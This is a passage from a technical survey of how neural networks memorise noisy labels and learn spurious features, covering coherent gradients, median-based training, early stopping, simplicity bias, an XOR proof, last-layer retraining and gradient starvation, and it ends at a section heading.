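In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that this mechanism explains why networks with enough capacity to memorise their training data still do well on new data. According to the hypothesis, similar examples have similar gradients, which add up when averaged, so the weights change fastest in directions that help many examples at once. These changes should carry over to new data, because leaving out any one training example would hardly alter them.

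Whether two examples are similar depends on the network's weights, which change during training, so Chatterjee tested the idea indirectly. He shuffled the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The same network reached 100% training accuracy on all five versions, but took longer when more labels were shuffled. In the partly shuffled versions, it fitted the correct labels faster than the wrong ones.

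This fits the hypothesis, but random labels could slow training for other reasons too. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured how well the gradients of $m$ examples agree:

$$m\,\alpha=m\,\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the } g_i\rVert^2}{\text{mean of the } \lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

This is roughly the number of examples that one example's gradient helps, counting the example itself. It is 50.5 for the 100 examples above and would be 1 without the shared direction. For a 50-layer network and a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it stayed around 20 while the loss was falling and peaked at about 40. When random pixels replaced the photographs, it usually stayed below 5.

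The measure can be high even when one layer is memorising, if the gradients of the other layers agree. In AlexNet, an older image network, it also reached 40 on random pixels. The first layer's gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, with a value of about 1, but those of later layers agreed well and raised the overall figure.

### Replacing the mean with a clipped mean or a median

A more direct test is to remove the private directions from the update and see whether memorisation stops. Chatterjee did this on MNIST by sorting the 100 gradient values in a batch, separately for each weight, and clipping the few largest and smallest to less extreme values. This mostly removes components that appear in only one gradient and keeps those that most gradients share. When he clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of labels that were correct.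 With stronger clipping, training and test accuracy peaked and then fell, partly because a clipped step does not always reduce the loss.

Clipping needs a separate gradient for each example, which is impractical for large networks. Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, split each batch into three groups, averaged the gradients within each group and took the median of the three averages for each weight. Ideally, a gradient component that comes from only one example appears in only one group, so the median is zero. They also tried a less computationally demanding version that takes the median of the current batch's gradient and the previous two.

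They trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet with half of the labels randomised. Ordinary training fitted both correct and wrong labels, while the less compute-intensive median fitted the correct ones well and did not learn the wrong ones. When they took the mean of the same three gradients instead, the network memorised almost exactly as it did in ordinary training, so the effect came from the median and not from averaging over successive steps.

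The median also suppressed real photographs that were hard to learn. Zielinski and colleagues trained eight networks to 50% training accuracy and counted how many of them misclassified each photograph. Ordinary training eventually fits all the photographs. The version of the median that takes less compute fitted 99% of the photographs that all eight networks had classified correctly, but only 61% of those that all eight had misclassified, which made up about a third of the dataset. Training also became less stable.

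The effect on test accuracy is harder to judge, because Chatterjee and Zielinski give the gap between training and test accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet, the median of three groups reduced this gap from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points. When they replaced half of the training images with random noise, it reduced the gap from 77.13 to 25.90 points, but mostly because training accuracy was less than 50%, compared with 100% for ordinary training. If the gaps are from the end of training, test accuracy was about 23% with ordinary training and at most 24% with the median, so preventing memorisation hardly improved performance on new photographs.

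All of these methods combine gradients at every step, whereas merging combines weights after the branches have trained separately for a while. If each of $M$ branches takes a single step from the same weights $w$, the two are identical:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(w-\eta\,g_m)=w-\eta\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}g_m.$$

Merging after every step is therefore ordinary training with a larger batch, and memorises noise in the same way. Any additional benefit must come from what happens between merges. Merging averages the branches, so a change made by only one branch shrinks to $1/M$ of its size, whereas a median would remove it. The experiments with clipping and medians are good evidence that private directions cause memorisation, but they do not show that merging prevents it.

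### Early stopping

Researchers already knew that networks fit noise late when Chatterjee proposed his explanation. Zhang and colleagues had found that networks can fit completely random labels. Building on this, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then declined as the network fitted the random ones.

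Arpit and colleagues also trained 100 networks on MNIST for one epoch, each with its own starting weights and data order. Nearly all the networks got the same real images right and the same ones wrong. When random pixels replaced the digits, the number of networks that got an image right varied between images no more than chance would predict, which suggests that the networks were fitting each image separately.

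They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first. Chatterjee and Zielinski think the order depends instead on how many examples share a pattern. They trained AlexNet on one ImageNet photograph at a time, using 500 that networks consistently learn early and 500 that networks consistently learn late. The early ones took 43.12 steps on average and the late ones 40.76, with no statistically significant difference. A photograph that is hard to learn in a large dataset is therefore not necessarily hard to learn by itself.

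Early stopping uses this order. Developers monitor accuracy on held-out data and keep the weights from when it peaks, before the network has memorised much noise. Another option is dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

Early stopping can also keep a network from learning rare but correctly labelled examples. Maini, Garg and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* that the epoch at which a network first gets an example right can't be used to tell whether a late one is mislabelled or belongs to a rare subgroup. Feldman and Zhang examine a theory that, when the data contain many rare and atypical examples, a network has to memorise them to get close to the lowest possible test error. If that theory is right, a method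 that suppresses everything learned from only a few examples will lose some accuracy on rare cases.

### A theory of learning with wrong labels

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that training with some wrong labels has two stages in a model much like that of Shen and colleagues. The main differences are that this model has only one core feature, uses a plain ReLU activation, and has a fixed share of wrong labels in each class, always less than half. The core feature still follows the true label.

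The theorem assumes that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ stays of constant order as the problem grows. In the linear example, if the private patterns had length $\sigma$ instead of 1, their contribution to the output would initially grow $\sigma^2/100$ times as fast as that of the shared pattern. The two would grow equally fast at $\sigma=10$, where $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=1$. The theorem therefore covers data in which the contributions of the feature and the noise grow at similar speeds, and the first stage happens only if the feature's contribution grows somewhat faster.

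In the first stage, all the examples still substantially influence the gradient. The network's overlaps with the feature and the noise patterns both grow to a constant size, but the overlap with the feature stays larger. At the end of this stage, the network gives every training example its true label, even when the label in the training data is wrong. Stopping there gives a test error of at most $e^{-d/(C'n)}$ for some constant $C'$, which is tiny because the theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$. At that point, the loss is at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ for each correctly labelled example and at least $\log 2$ for each wrongly labelled one, which supports the common practice of discarding examples with a high loss.

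In the second stage, the gradients of the correctly labelled examples shrink, and those of the wrongly labelled examples dominate. These weaken the overlap with the feature and strengthen the overlap with each wrongly labelled example's own noise pattern. The feature's overlap stays positive, but the noise outweighs it for a constant fraction of the wrongly labelled examples, so the network outputs their wrong labels. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the lower of the two classes' label error rates.

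That last result relies on an unusual test set, where every example contains a noise pattern copied from the training data, plus some fresh noise. The paper uses these copies to represent spurious features. If the test noise were entirely new, the memorised patterns would be nearly at right angles to anything in the test set and should do little harm, as in the linear example. The theorem therefore does not explain why accuracy falls on ordinary held-out images. Zielinski and colleagues conjecture that some wrong labels agree by chance, so the network learns false patterns shared across those examples, and these patterns also affect its answers on new images.

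The paper's experiments show both stages. In a simulation with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% wrong labels, accuracy on the wrong labels first dropped to zero and then rose. Here $d$ was well below $n^2=10{,}000$, so the stages can appear at a lower dimension than the proof requires. When a standard image network was trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% wrong labels, its accuracy on the wrong labels also dropped and later rose to 100%. Its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels throughout training.

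### Late does not mean never

A large enough network will still fit the noise if it trains for long enough, and the delay can be modest. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. For one of their wider networks, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images closely followed $a+b/n$. The constant $a$ was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, while $b$ was about 75,000 for both. With all 50,000 images, the network needed about 12 epochs for true labels and about three times as many, 36, for random ones.

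Although the number of epochs fell as the dataset grew, the total number of steps rose, because larger datasets have more steps per epoch. At a fixed batch size, going from 3,125 to 50,000 random-label images reduced the epochs from about 59 to 36 but multiplied the steps by about ten. Noise learning therefore slowed, as the earlier argument predicts, but less than in proportion to $n$. The steps per example fell even with random pixels, so the network did not memorise the examples independently. Attri and Guth do not know why. Arpit and colleagues had found that noisy datasets needed more epochs as they grew. A difference in capacity might explain the opposite trends, since Attri and Guth's narrower networks could not memorise the larger sets.

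*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found a similar dependence on dataset size in small generative models trained on data that follow a rule. Memorising $N$ training examples took about $35\,N^{1.14}$ steps, however complex the rule was. More complex rules took longer to learn, so the trend suggests that a model would memorise its training examples before it learned a sufficiently complex rule.

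The order can also reverse when the noise is large or the feature is rare, as the cutoff $\rho_k=\sigma^q/n$ in the previous section implies. In grokking, a network fits its training data first and learns the general rule only much later. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) analyses this as a race between memorisation and generalisation in networks trained on modular division. Models with less capacity took longer to memorise, which gives them more time to learn the rule first.

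Networks that memorise the same noise can behave differently on new data. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their answers on new images became more confident and more different as training went on. Averaging the outputs of such networks could therefore cancel some of the effects of memorisation on new images, though not on the training images. The branches of a merged model may disagree less because they share a starting point.

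## When spurious features are learned first

Jain and colleagues extend their conclusion from noise to spurious features by assuming that networks learn spurious features slowly too. The results on noise cannot support that assumption, and the learning-time formula suggests it is false for a common feature such as grass.

That formula depends on how well a feature's presence correlates with the label and how strong the feature is in the input. It leaves out how complex a function must be to detect the feature, because every feature in that model is a fixed direction that one weight vector can match. Real features differ greatly in this complexity, and a patch of green, for example, is easier to detect than the outline of a cow.

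### Correlation and strength

Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. These examples form the majority group, and the other $1-\alpha$ form the minority group. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, compare how fast the two features start to influence the output of a very wide network. At the start of training, the output $h_j$ on example $j$ changes on average at the rate

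$$\frac{dh_j}{dt}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x_j,x_i)\,y_i,$$

where $K(x_j,x_i)$ measures how much a training step on example $i$ moves the output on example $j$. They assume that $K$ is the sum of a core part $\beta_c\,y_jy_i$ and a spurious part $\beta_s\,a_ja_i$, where $a_i=\pm1$ is the label that the spurious feature points to.

In the core part, every term of the sum contains $y_i^2=1$, so the core contribution grows at the rate $\beta_c/2$. In the spurious part, $a_iy_i$ is $+1$ for a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples and $-1$ for the rest, which gives a rate of $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)/2$. The spurious feature is therefore faster exactly when

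$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

The spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when $\alpha=0.95$, but five times as strong when $\alpha=0.6$. When the condition holds, the loss on minority examples rises at first because the network is learning to misclassify them.

The strengths in this inequality belong to $K$, not to the features in the input. The paper checks the condition on a linear model with inputs $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$, and reports that the behaviour changes where the inequality predicts. But in that model $K$ contains the squares of the input sizes, so a direct calculation puts the boundary at $\beta_s^2(2\alpha-1)=\beta_c^2$. This changes the required ratio $\beta_s/\beta_c$ only from 1.11 to 1.05 at $\alpha=0.95$, but from 5 to 2.2 at $\alpha=0.6$.

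A theorem in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) supports the squared version for a two-layer network that behaves almost linearly early in training. The contribution of a core feature $v_c$ to the output grows in proportion to $\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,n_c/n$, where $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class. The contribution of a spurious feature $v_s$ grows in proportion to $\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,d_s/n$, where $d_s$ is the difference between the numbers of examples with the feature in the two classes. For the cow photographs, $n_c/n$ is 0.5 and $d_s/n$ is 0.45, so the contribution of grass grows faster if its squared length is more than 11% larger than that of the cow.

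How consistent each feature is across examples also matters. Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variation between examples divided by its length. At the end of this early, almost linear phase, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios of the spurious and core features. For example, if a handwritten digit's colour is the spurious feature and its ratio is a tenth of the shape's, the shape contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1.

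They tested this on coloured handwritten digits in five classes, where 99.5% of each class's training images had the same colour. During the first two epochs, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on colour. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, here colour. It was 0% at the end of ordinary training.

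Because the network picked up the colour so early, Yang and colleagues could use its outputs after two epochs to separate majority from minority examples. They clustered the outputs within each class and retrained, sampling the small clusters more often, which raised worst-group accuracy to 83.0%. The same method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet. In a network trained from random weights on part of ImageNet, a link between green leaves and insects was visible by epoch 8.

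Merging may have trouble suppressing spurious features that are learned this early. The branches in DART are copies of a partly trained model, so a spurious feature learned in the first few epochs may already be in every branch when they separate.

However, a feature's strength can outweigh its correlation with the label. The cubic network of Deng and colleagues learns the spurious feature first if $\beta_c^3<\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1)$, where the strengths are now the features' sizes in the input. They generated 10,000 training examples with $\alpha=0.98$, $\beta_c=0.2$ and $\beta_s=1$. The trained network classified 97.71% of all test examples correctly, but none in the worst group. When they swapped the two strengths and kept $\alpha$ at 0.98, the network learned the core feature.

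### Simple and complex functions

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, even when the complex ones predict the label better. Researchers call this *simplicity bias*. Measuring its effect requires data in which each feature's complexity can vary while everything else stays the same.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built such data from lists of $+1$s and $-1$s. In their main examples, each feature is a parity, which is the product of some of the entries in the list. Changing any one of these entries flips the product's sign, so no smaller set of them gives any information about it. The core feature is a parity of $c$ entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a parity of $s$ other entries and equals the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the data points.

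Parities of more inputs produce a weaker gradient at the start. For a list of $n$ inputs, each additional input in the parity shrinks the gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. Up to constants, the ratio of the spurious gradient to the core gradient is therefore

$$(2\alpha-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

With 100 inputs, a two-input spurious parity and a four-input core parity, the ratio of the spurious feature's initial gradient to the core feature's is $100\,(2\alpha-1)$. If the spurious feature agrees with the label only 60% of the time ($\alpha = 0.6$), its initial gradient is still about 20 times as large. A simple feature can therefore be learned first even when it is only weakly correlated with the label.

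Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 units on a constant supply of new examples and counted the epochs until it learned the core feature. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the spurious correlation had little effect up to a certain level, but above that level the delay increased sharply. The researchers suggest that below this level the core feature still has the larger initial gradient.

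A network sometimes learns the spurious feature alongside the core feature, not in a separate phase. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions as both the core and the spurious feature. A staircase function takes the sign of a sum of parities of increasing size, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, and a network can learn it one step at a time. The network learned parts of both staircases during the same period.

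This limits the method of Yang and colleagues, which relies on the spurious feature dominating early outputs. When Qiu and colleagues tried it on the staircase data, the intersection of the minority group it found and the real one was always less than half the size of their union. Results were similar for images with harder spurious features. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks favour such methods because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

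### The XOR result

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed proof that a network can learn a spurious feature first. Every example has $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y=-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are the same. The spurious feature is the third input, $x_3$, which equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples. The other examples form the minority group, a fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. The remaining inputs are random.

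Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ by itself gives any information about the label. The smallest network that computes the XOR exactly has four units, two for the direction $x_1-x_2$ and two for $x_1+x_2$. Using the spurious feature requires only a weight on $x_3$.

The network has $p$ units with ReLU activations:

$$f(x)=\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x).$$

SGD trains both the input weights $w_j$ and the output weights $a_j$, with the logistic loss and a new random batch at every step. At the start, each $w_j$ is a random vector of length $\theta$ and each $a_j$ is $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is small.

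While the outputs are close to zero, one unit's weight on $x_3$, written $w_{\text{sp}}$, changes per step by about

$$\eta\,a\left(\tfrac12-\lambda\right).$$

The update to the output weight $a$ in turn includes a term proportional to $w_{\text{sp}}$. If $a$ and $w_{\text{sp}}$ have the same sign, each makes the other grow, and $w_{\text{sp}}$ grows exponentially.

The part of $w$ along the XOR direction, $x_1-x_2$, can also grow exponentially, but it starts much more weakly. A unit gets hardly any push in that direction until it already has some weight there. Ignoring logarithms, the constant part of the push is smaller than for $x_3$ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 100 with 10,000 inputs. Exponential growth then preserves or widens the gap.

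LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** lasts about $\sqrt{\log d}/(\eta\sqrt d)$ steps. In some units, $w_{\text{sp}}$ and $a$ start with opposite signs. The gradient pushes $w_{\text{sp}}$ through zero, and from then on the signs match.
- **Phase Ib** lasts about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. The weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially until it dominates all other weights, and the network's answer is almost always the value of $x_3$.
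- **Phase II** takes up most of training, about $\frac1\eta\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d}+\log\frac1\theta\right)$ steps. The network now classifies the majority examples correctly, so their gradients shrink. This slows the growth of the spurious feature and suppresses that of the core feature.

The core feature grows much more slowly in Phase II. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average size of the network's output on typical examples. The output favors the label that $x_3$ points to, so a larger $\bar\gamma$ means more confidence in the correct label on majority examples and a larger error on minority ones. The growth rate of the core feature now contains a factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident in $x_3$.

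Theorem 3.2 gives the outcome. With very high probability, after a number of steps of order $\log d/\eta$ (slightly fewer if $\theta$ is relatively large), there is a large constant $C$ such that

$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C}.$$

As $d$ grows, the first therefore approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. The second is worse than guessing, which would get half of the minority examples right. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2023 that, without the spurious input, the same kind of network can learn the XOR from a number of examples equal to $d$ times a power of $\log d$. The new theorem shows that, for one range of starting weights, the network still relies on $x_3$ after about that many examples. For much smaller starting weights, the proof uses far larger batches, and the network fails to learn the XOR despite the additional data.

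The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be far below $1/\log d$, so the minority group's share of the data must shrink to zero as $d$ grows. The value of $1/\log d$ is 0.22 for $d=100$ and 0.07 for $d=10^6$. Only Phase II, which concerns how long the network continues to neglect the core feature, needs this condition. The analysis of Phase I, which shows that the network learns the spurious feature first, also holds for a constant $\lambda$.

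A simulation with $d=100$, ten units, $\lambda=0.1$ and batches of 5,000 showed the predicted phases. The weight on $x_3$ grew rapidly and then levelled off, while the weights in the XOR direction stayed small. The result therefore does not require very large dimensions, although these inputs are far simpler than images.

### When the core feature catches up

If $\lambda$ stays constant, the minority examples eventually limit the spurious feature. In Phase II, $w_{\text{sp}}$ changes per step by about

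$$\eta\,w_{\text{sp}}\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

The bracket reaches zero when the network's confidence in $x_3$ matches how often $x_3$ is right. With $\lambda=0.1$, the spurious feature stops growing once the network is 90% confident. The network is still confidently wrong on the minority examples, so those examples keep pushing it towards the XOR.

Qiu and colleagues calculated how strong this push is for parities in general. If part of the network already predicts the label from the spurious feature as well as possible, its error is $1-\alpha$ on majority examples and $\alpha$ on minority examples. The average error, weighted by group size, is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ in an untrained network. The gradient for the core feature is therefore $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times what it would be without the spurious correlation, which is 0.36 at $\alpha=0.9$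 and 0.04 at $\alpha=0.99$. The core feature takes longer to learn, but its gradient does not disappear, and in their experiments the network eventually fitted it perfectly even at $\alpha=0.99$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for constant $\lambda$. In simulations with a larger $\lambda$, the weight on $x_3$ first rose and then fell, and several units switched to the XOR direction around step 500. The network ended up with separate sets of units for the two features. It could then reach high accuracy on both the majority and the minority group.

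They also prove a result for a simplified model with one unit, in which the core feature starts very small and the spurious feature has already levelled off. The core feature then grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

A core weight that starts at 0.001 takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the spurious weight when $\lambda$ is 0.01 as when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and about 31 times as long when $\lambda$ is 0.001. The calculation leaves out how the growing core feature changes the errors and how several units interact, so it suggests how the delay depends on $\lambda$ but doesn't predict how long the delay would be in a full network.

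Qiu and colleagues found that the network kept a strongly correlated spurious feature long after it had learned the core feature, even with regularisation, which penalises large weights, but that the spurious feature faded when the correlation was about $\alpha=0.6$. An incomplete core feature leaves some errors that the spurious feature can still reduce on average, so gradient descent does not remove the spurious feature entirely.

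### Retraining the last layer

If a network learns both features, its mistakes on the minority group may come from how it combines them. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed that a network trained in the standard way often learns the core feature well but gives the spurious feature too much weight in this sum. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) describes this as the key hypothesis behind their method.

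A 50-layer network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as one that had never seen a misleading background. Its class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so a misleading background could outweigh the bird.

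The Waterbirds network had first trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it saw any of the misleading backgrounds. Tests without this pretraining used images made of two halves. The top half showed the simple spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last-layer features, using data in which the two halves were unrelated.

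When the halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier recovered the core feature with almost the best possible accuracy. When they agreed in every image, the original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The new classifier still classified the digits and the clothes well, but did much worse on cars and trucks. These results show that the last layer contains information about the core feature, a weaker condition than an overlap of about 1. Even a modest amount of this information can be enough for a linear classifier trained on balanced data.

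The same procedure works as a remedy when all the earlier layers are frozen and the last one is retrained on data with equal numbers from each group. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 90.2% on Waterbirds when the balanced data came from the training set, and from 45.0% to 80.7% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, accuracy barely changed, from 58.2% to 58.0%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) later reported 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, but only 50% on a set of satellite images.

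Qiu and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network having separate groups of units for the core and spurious features. Retraining reduced the output weights of the spurious-feature units relative to those of the core-feature units. It helped most early in training, when the network had only partly learned the core feature.

Some studies found that retraining helped even without balanced groups, which suggested that the procedure itself might favour core features. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were worse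 balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of a network trained from the start with the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Hill and colleagues had expected a different explanation. They thought the features of training examples might collapse onto class averages dominated by the majority group, and that retraining on new examples would then find a better boundary between the classes. But the features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer was also still far from the boundary that theory predicts.

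Last-layer retraining works because balanced data show which feature is spurious. Merging branches that were all trained on the same unbalanced data doesn't add that information.

### Fast and slow cases

The table compares learning speeds with the speed for a common, simple core feature. The step counts are for the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, where the core feature took about 100 steps. The rare spurious feature is a logo of length 1 that appears only in ten cow photographs.

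| Pattern | Speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common, simple spurious feature | Fast: about 220 steps for grass, and ahead of the core feature if it is stronger or simpler | Many examples push the weights the same way |
| Rare spurious feature | Slow: about 10,000 steps for the logo | Few examples contribute to the gradient |
| Spurious feature more complex than the core feature | Usually slow, even if common | Its initial gradient is weak, by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ for each additional input in a parity of $n$-input data |
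| Noise pattern in one example | Slow: about 12,500 steps | Only one example contributes |

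## What the training loss leaves undecided

A network that detects grass and memorises the exceptions can have as low a training loss as one that recognises cows. Which of the many low-loss solutions training reaches depends on the algorithm, its settings and the starting weights. Researchers call the resulting preference the algorithm's *implicit bias*. SGD is commonly described as biased towards solutions that minimise the training loss alone, which means that it ignores accuracy on new data but doesn't specify which low-loss solution it will reach.

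### Two ways to fit the same photographs

Shen and colleagues write down two such solutions for their model, using a single channel and blank background patches:

$$w_{\text{core}}=\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\xi_i.$$

The solution $w_{\text{core}}$ is a sum of all the core features, and $w_{\text{noise}}$ is a sum of the training examples' noise patterns, each multiplied by its label. Take $\gamma=10$ and the earlier worked example, with 1,000 photographs, ten features and noise of length 2. On every training photograph, $w_{\text{core}}$ gives a correct output of about 9.3 and $w_{\text{noise}}$ gives one of about 39.3. The training loss is therefore lower for $w_{\text{noise}}$, at about $10^{-17}$, than for $w_{\text{core}}$, at about 0.0001. On a new photograph, $w_{\text{core}}$ still gives 9.3, while $w_{\text{noise}}$ gives around 0.001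 with a random sign, so its prediction is a guess.

Gradient descent that started at $w_{\text{noise}}$ would stay there, because every example's gradient would contain a factor of about $10^{-17}$. From small random weights, it ends up with a mixture of the two, which in the worked example is the common feature plus the noise patterns of the nine photographs with rare features. The result also depends on the data, since the same algorithm could end at a solution like $w_{\text{noise}}$ if the labels were random. Shen and colleagues conclude that classical measures of how much a network can fit cannot predict how well it will do on new data here.

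### Gradient starvation

The nine rare features stop growing because the network has already fitted the photographs that contain them in other ways. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this effect gradient starvation and describes how the most frequent features slow the learning of less frequent ones.

The effect also appears in a linear model with two equally frequent features. Both features appear in every example and always agree with the label, but the first has size $a$ and the second has size 1. Starting from zero, the two weights grow in the ratio $a:1$, so the features' contributions to the output grow in the ratio $a^2:1$. If training stops when the output reaches 5, the loss is about 0.007. Each feature then contributes 2.5 if $a=1$, but if $a=3$ the first contributes 4.5 and the second 0.5, even though the second is as reliable as before.

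Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turn this into a definition. Let $m_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(m_i^2)}<0.$$

In a very wide network that behaves almost linearly, a stronger feature provably starves a weaker one when the two partly share their examples. If they share none, the network learns each feature from separate examples, so neither is starved.

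They also trained a two-layer network with 500 units on points in a plane, where separating the two classes required a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes, and the network then used only that coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight penalties and switching to the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

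The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the model from fitting examples so well that their gradients vanish. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4% on handwritten digits whose colour mostly matched the label in training but mostly contradicted it in testing.

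The penalised network still learned the colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks relied on it and scored 9.4%, but the penalised one was much less confident. Shape could therefore outweigh colour when the digits were present. This fits the starvation account, but the colour test does not isolate starvation. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, while colour predicted 80% to 90%. Colour would therefore have been useful even to a network with no starvation. The researchers also tuned the methods on the test conditions.

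### The largest margin

Starvation slows a feature down but does not stop it completely, because the gradient of the logistic loss never reaches zero. For linear classifiers, the end point of very long training is known. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, consider training sets that some linear classifier $w\cdot x$ can fit without error. The loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so what matters is their direction. For any starting weights and a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

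$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ such that } y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most as fast as $\log\log t$. The direction therefore tends to that of $\hat w$, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a correct output of at least 1. This is the largest-margin solution. Among weight vectors of equal length, its direction gives the highest output on the example with the lowest one.

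A well-fitted example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its output grows. So as the weights grow, the examples with the lowest outputs supply nearly all of the gradient, and each step raises those outputs.

Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the error in direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but the error in direction by only about half. Real training stops long before the limit, so the order in which features are learned still affects the result.

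The theorem does not cover the network of Shen and colleagues, but vector length is still a useful rough guide. Suppose that each training photograph needs one patch with an overlap of 1. The sum of the ten core features has a squared length of 10, and memorising all 1,000 photographs requires a squared length of 250. The mixture of one core feature and nine noise patterns has the smallest squared length, $1+9/4=3.25$. Each rare feature serves only one photograph, and a noise pattern of length 2 needs a smaller weight than a core feature of length 1, so memorising that photograph adds less to the squared length than learning its rare feature.

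### A spurious feature and ten exceptions

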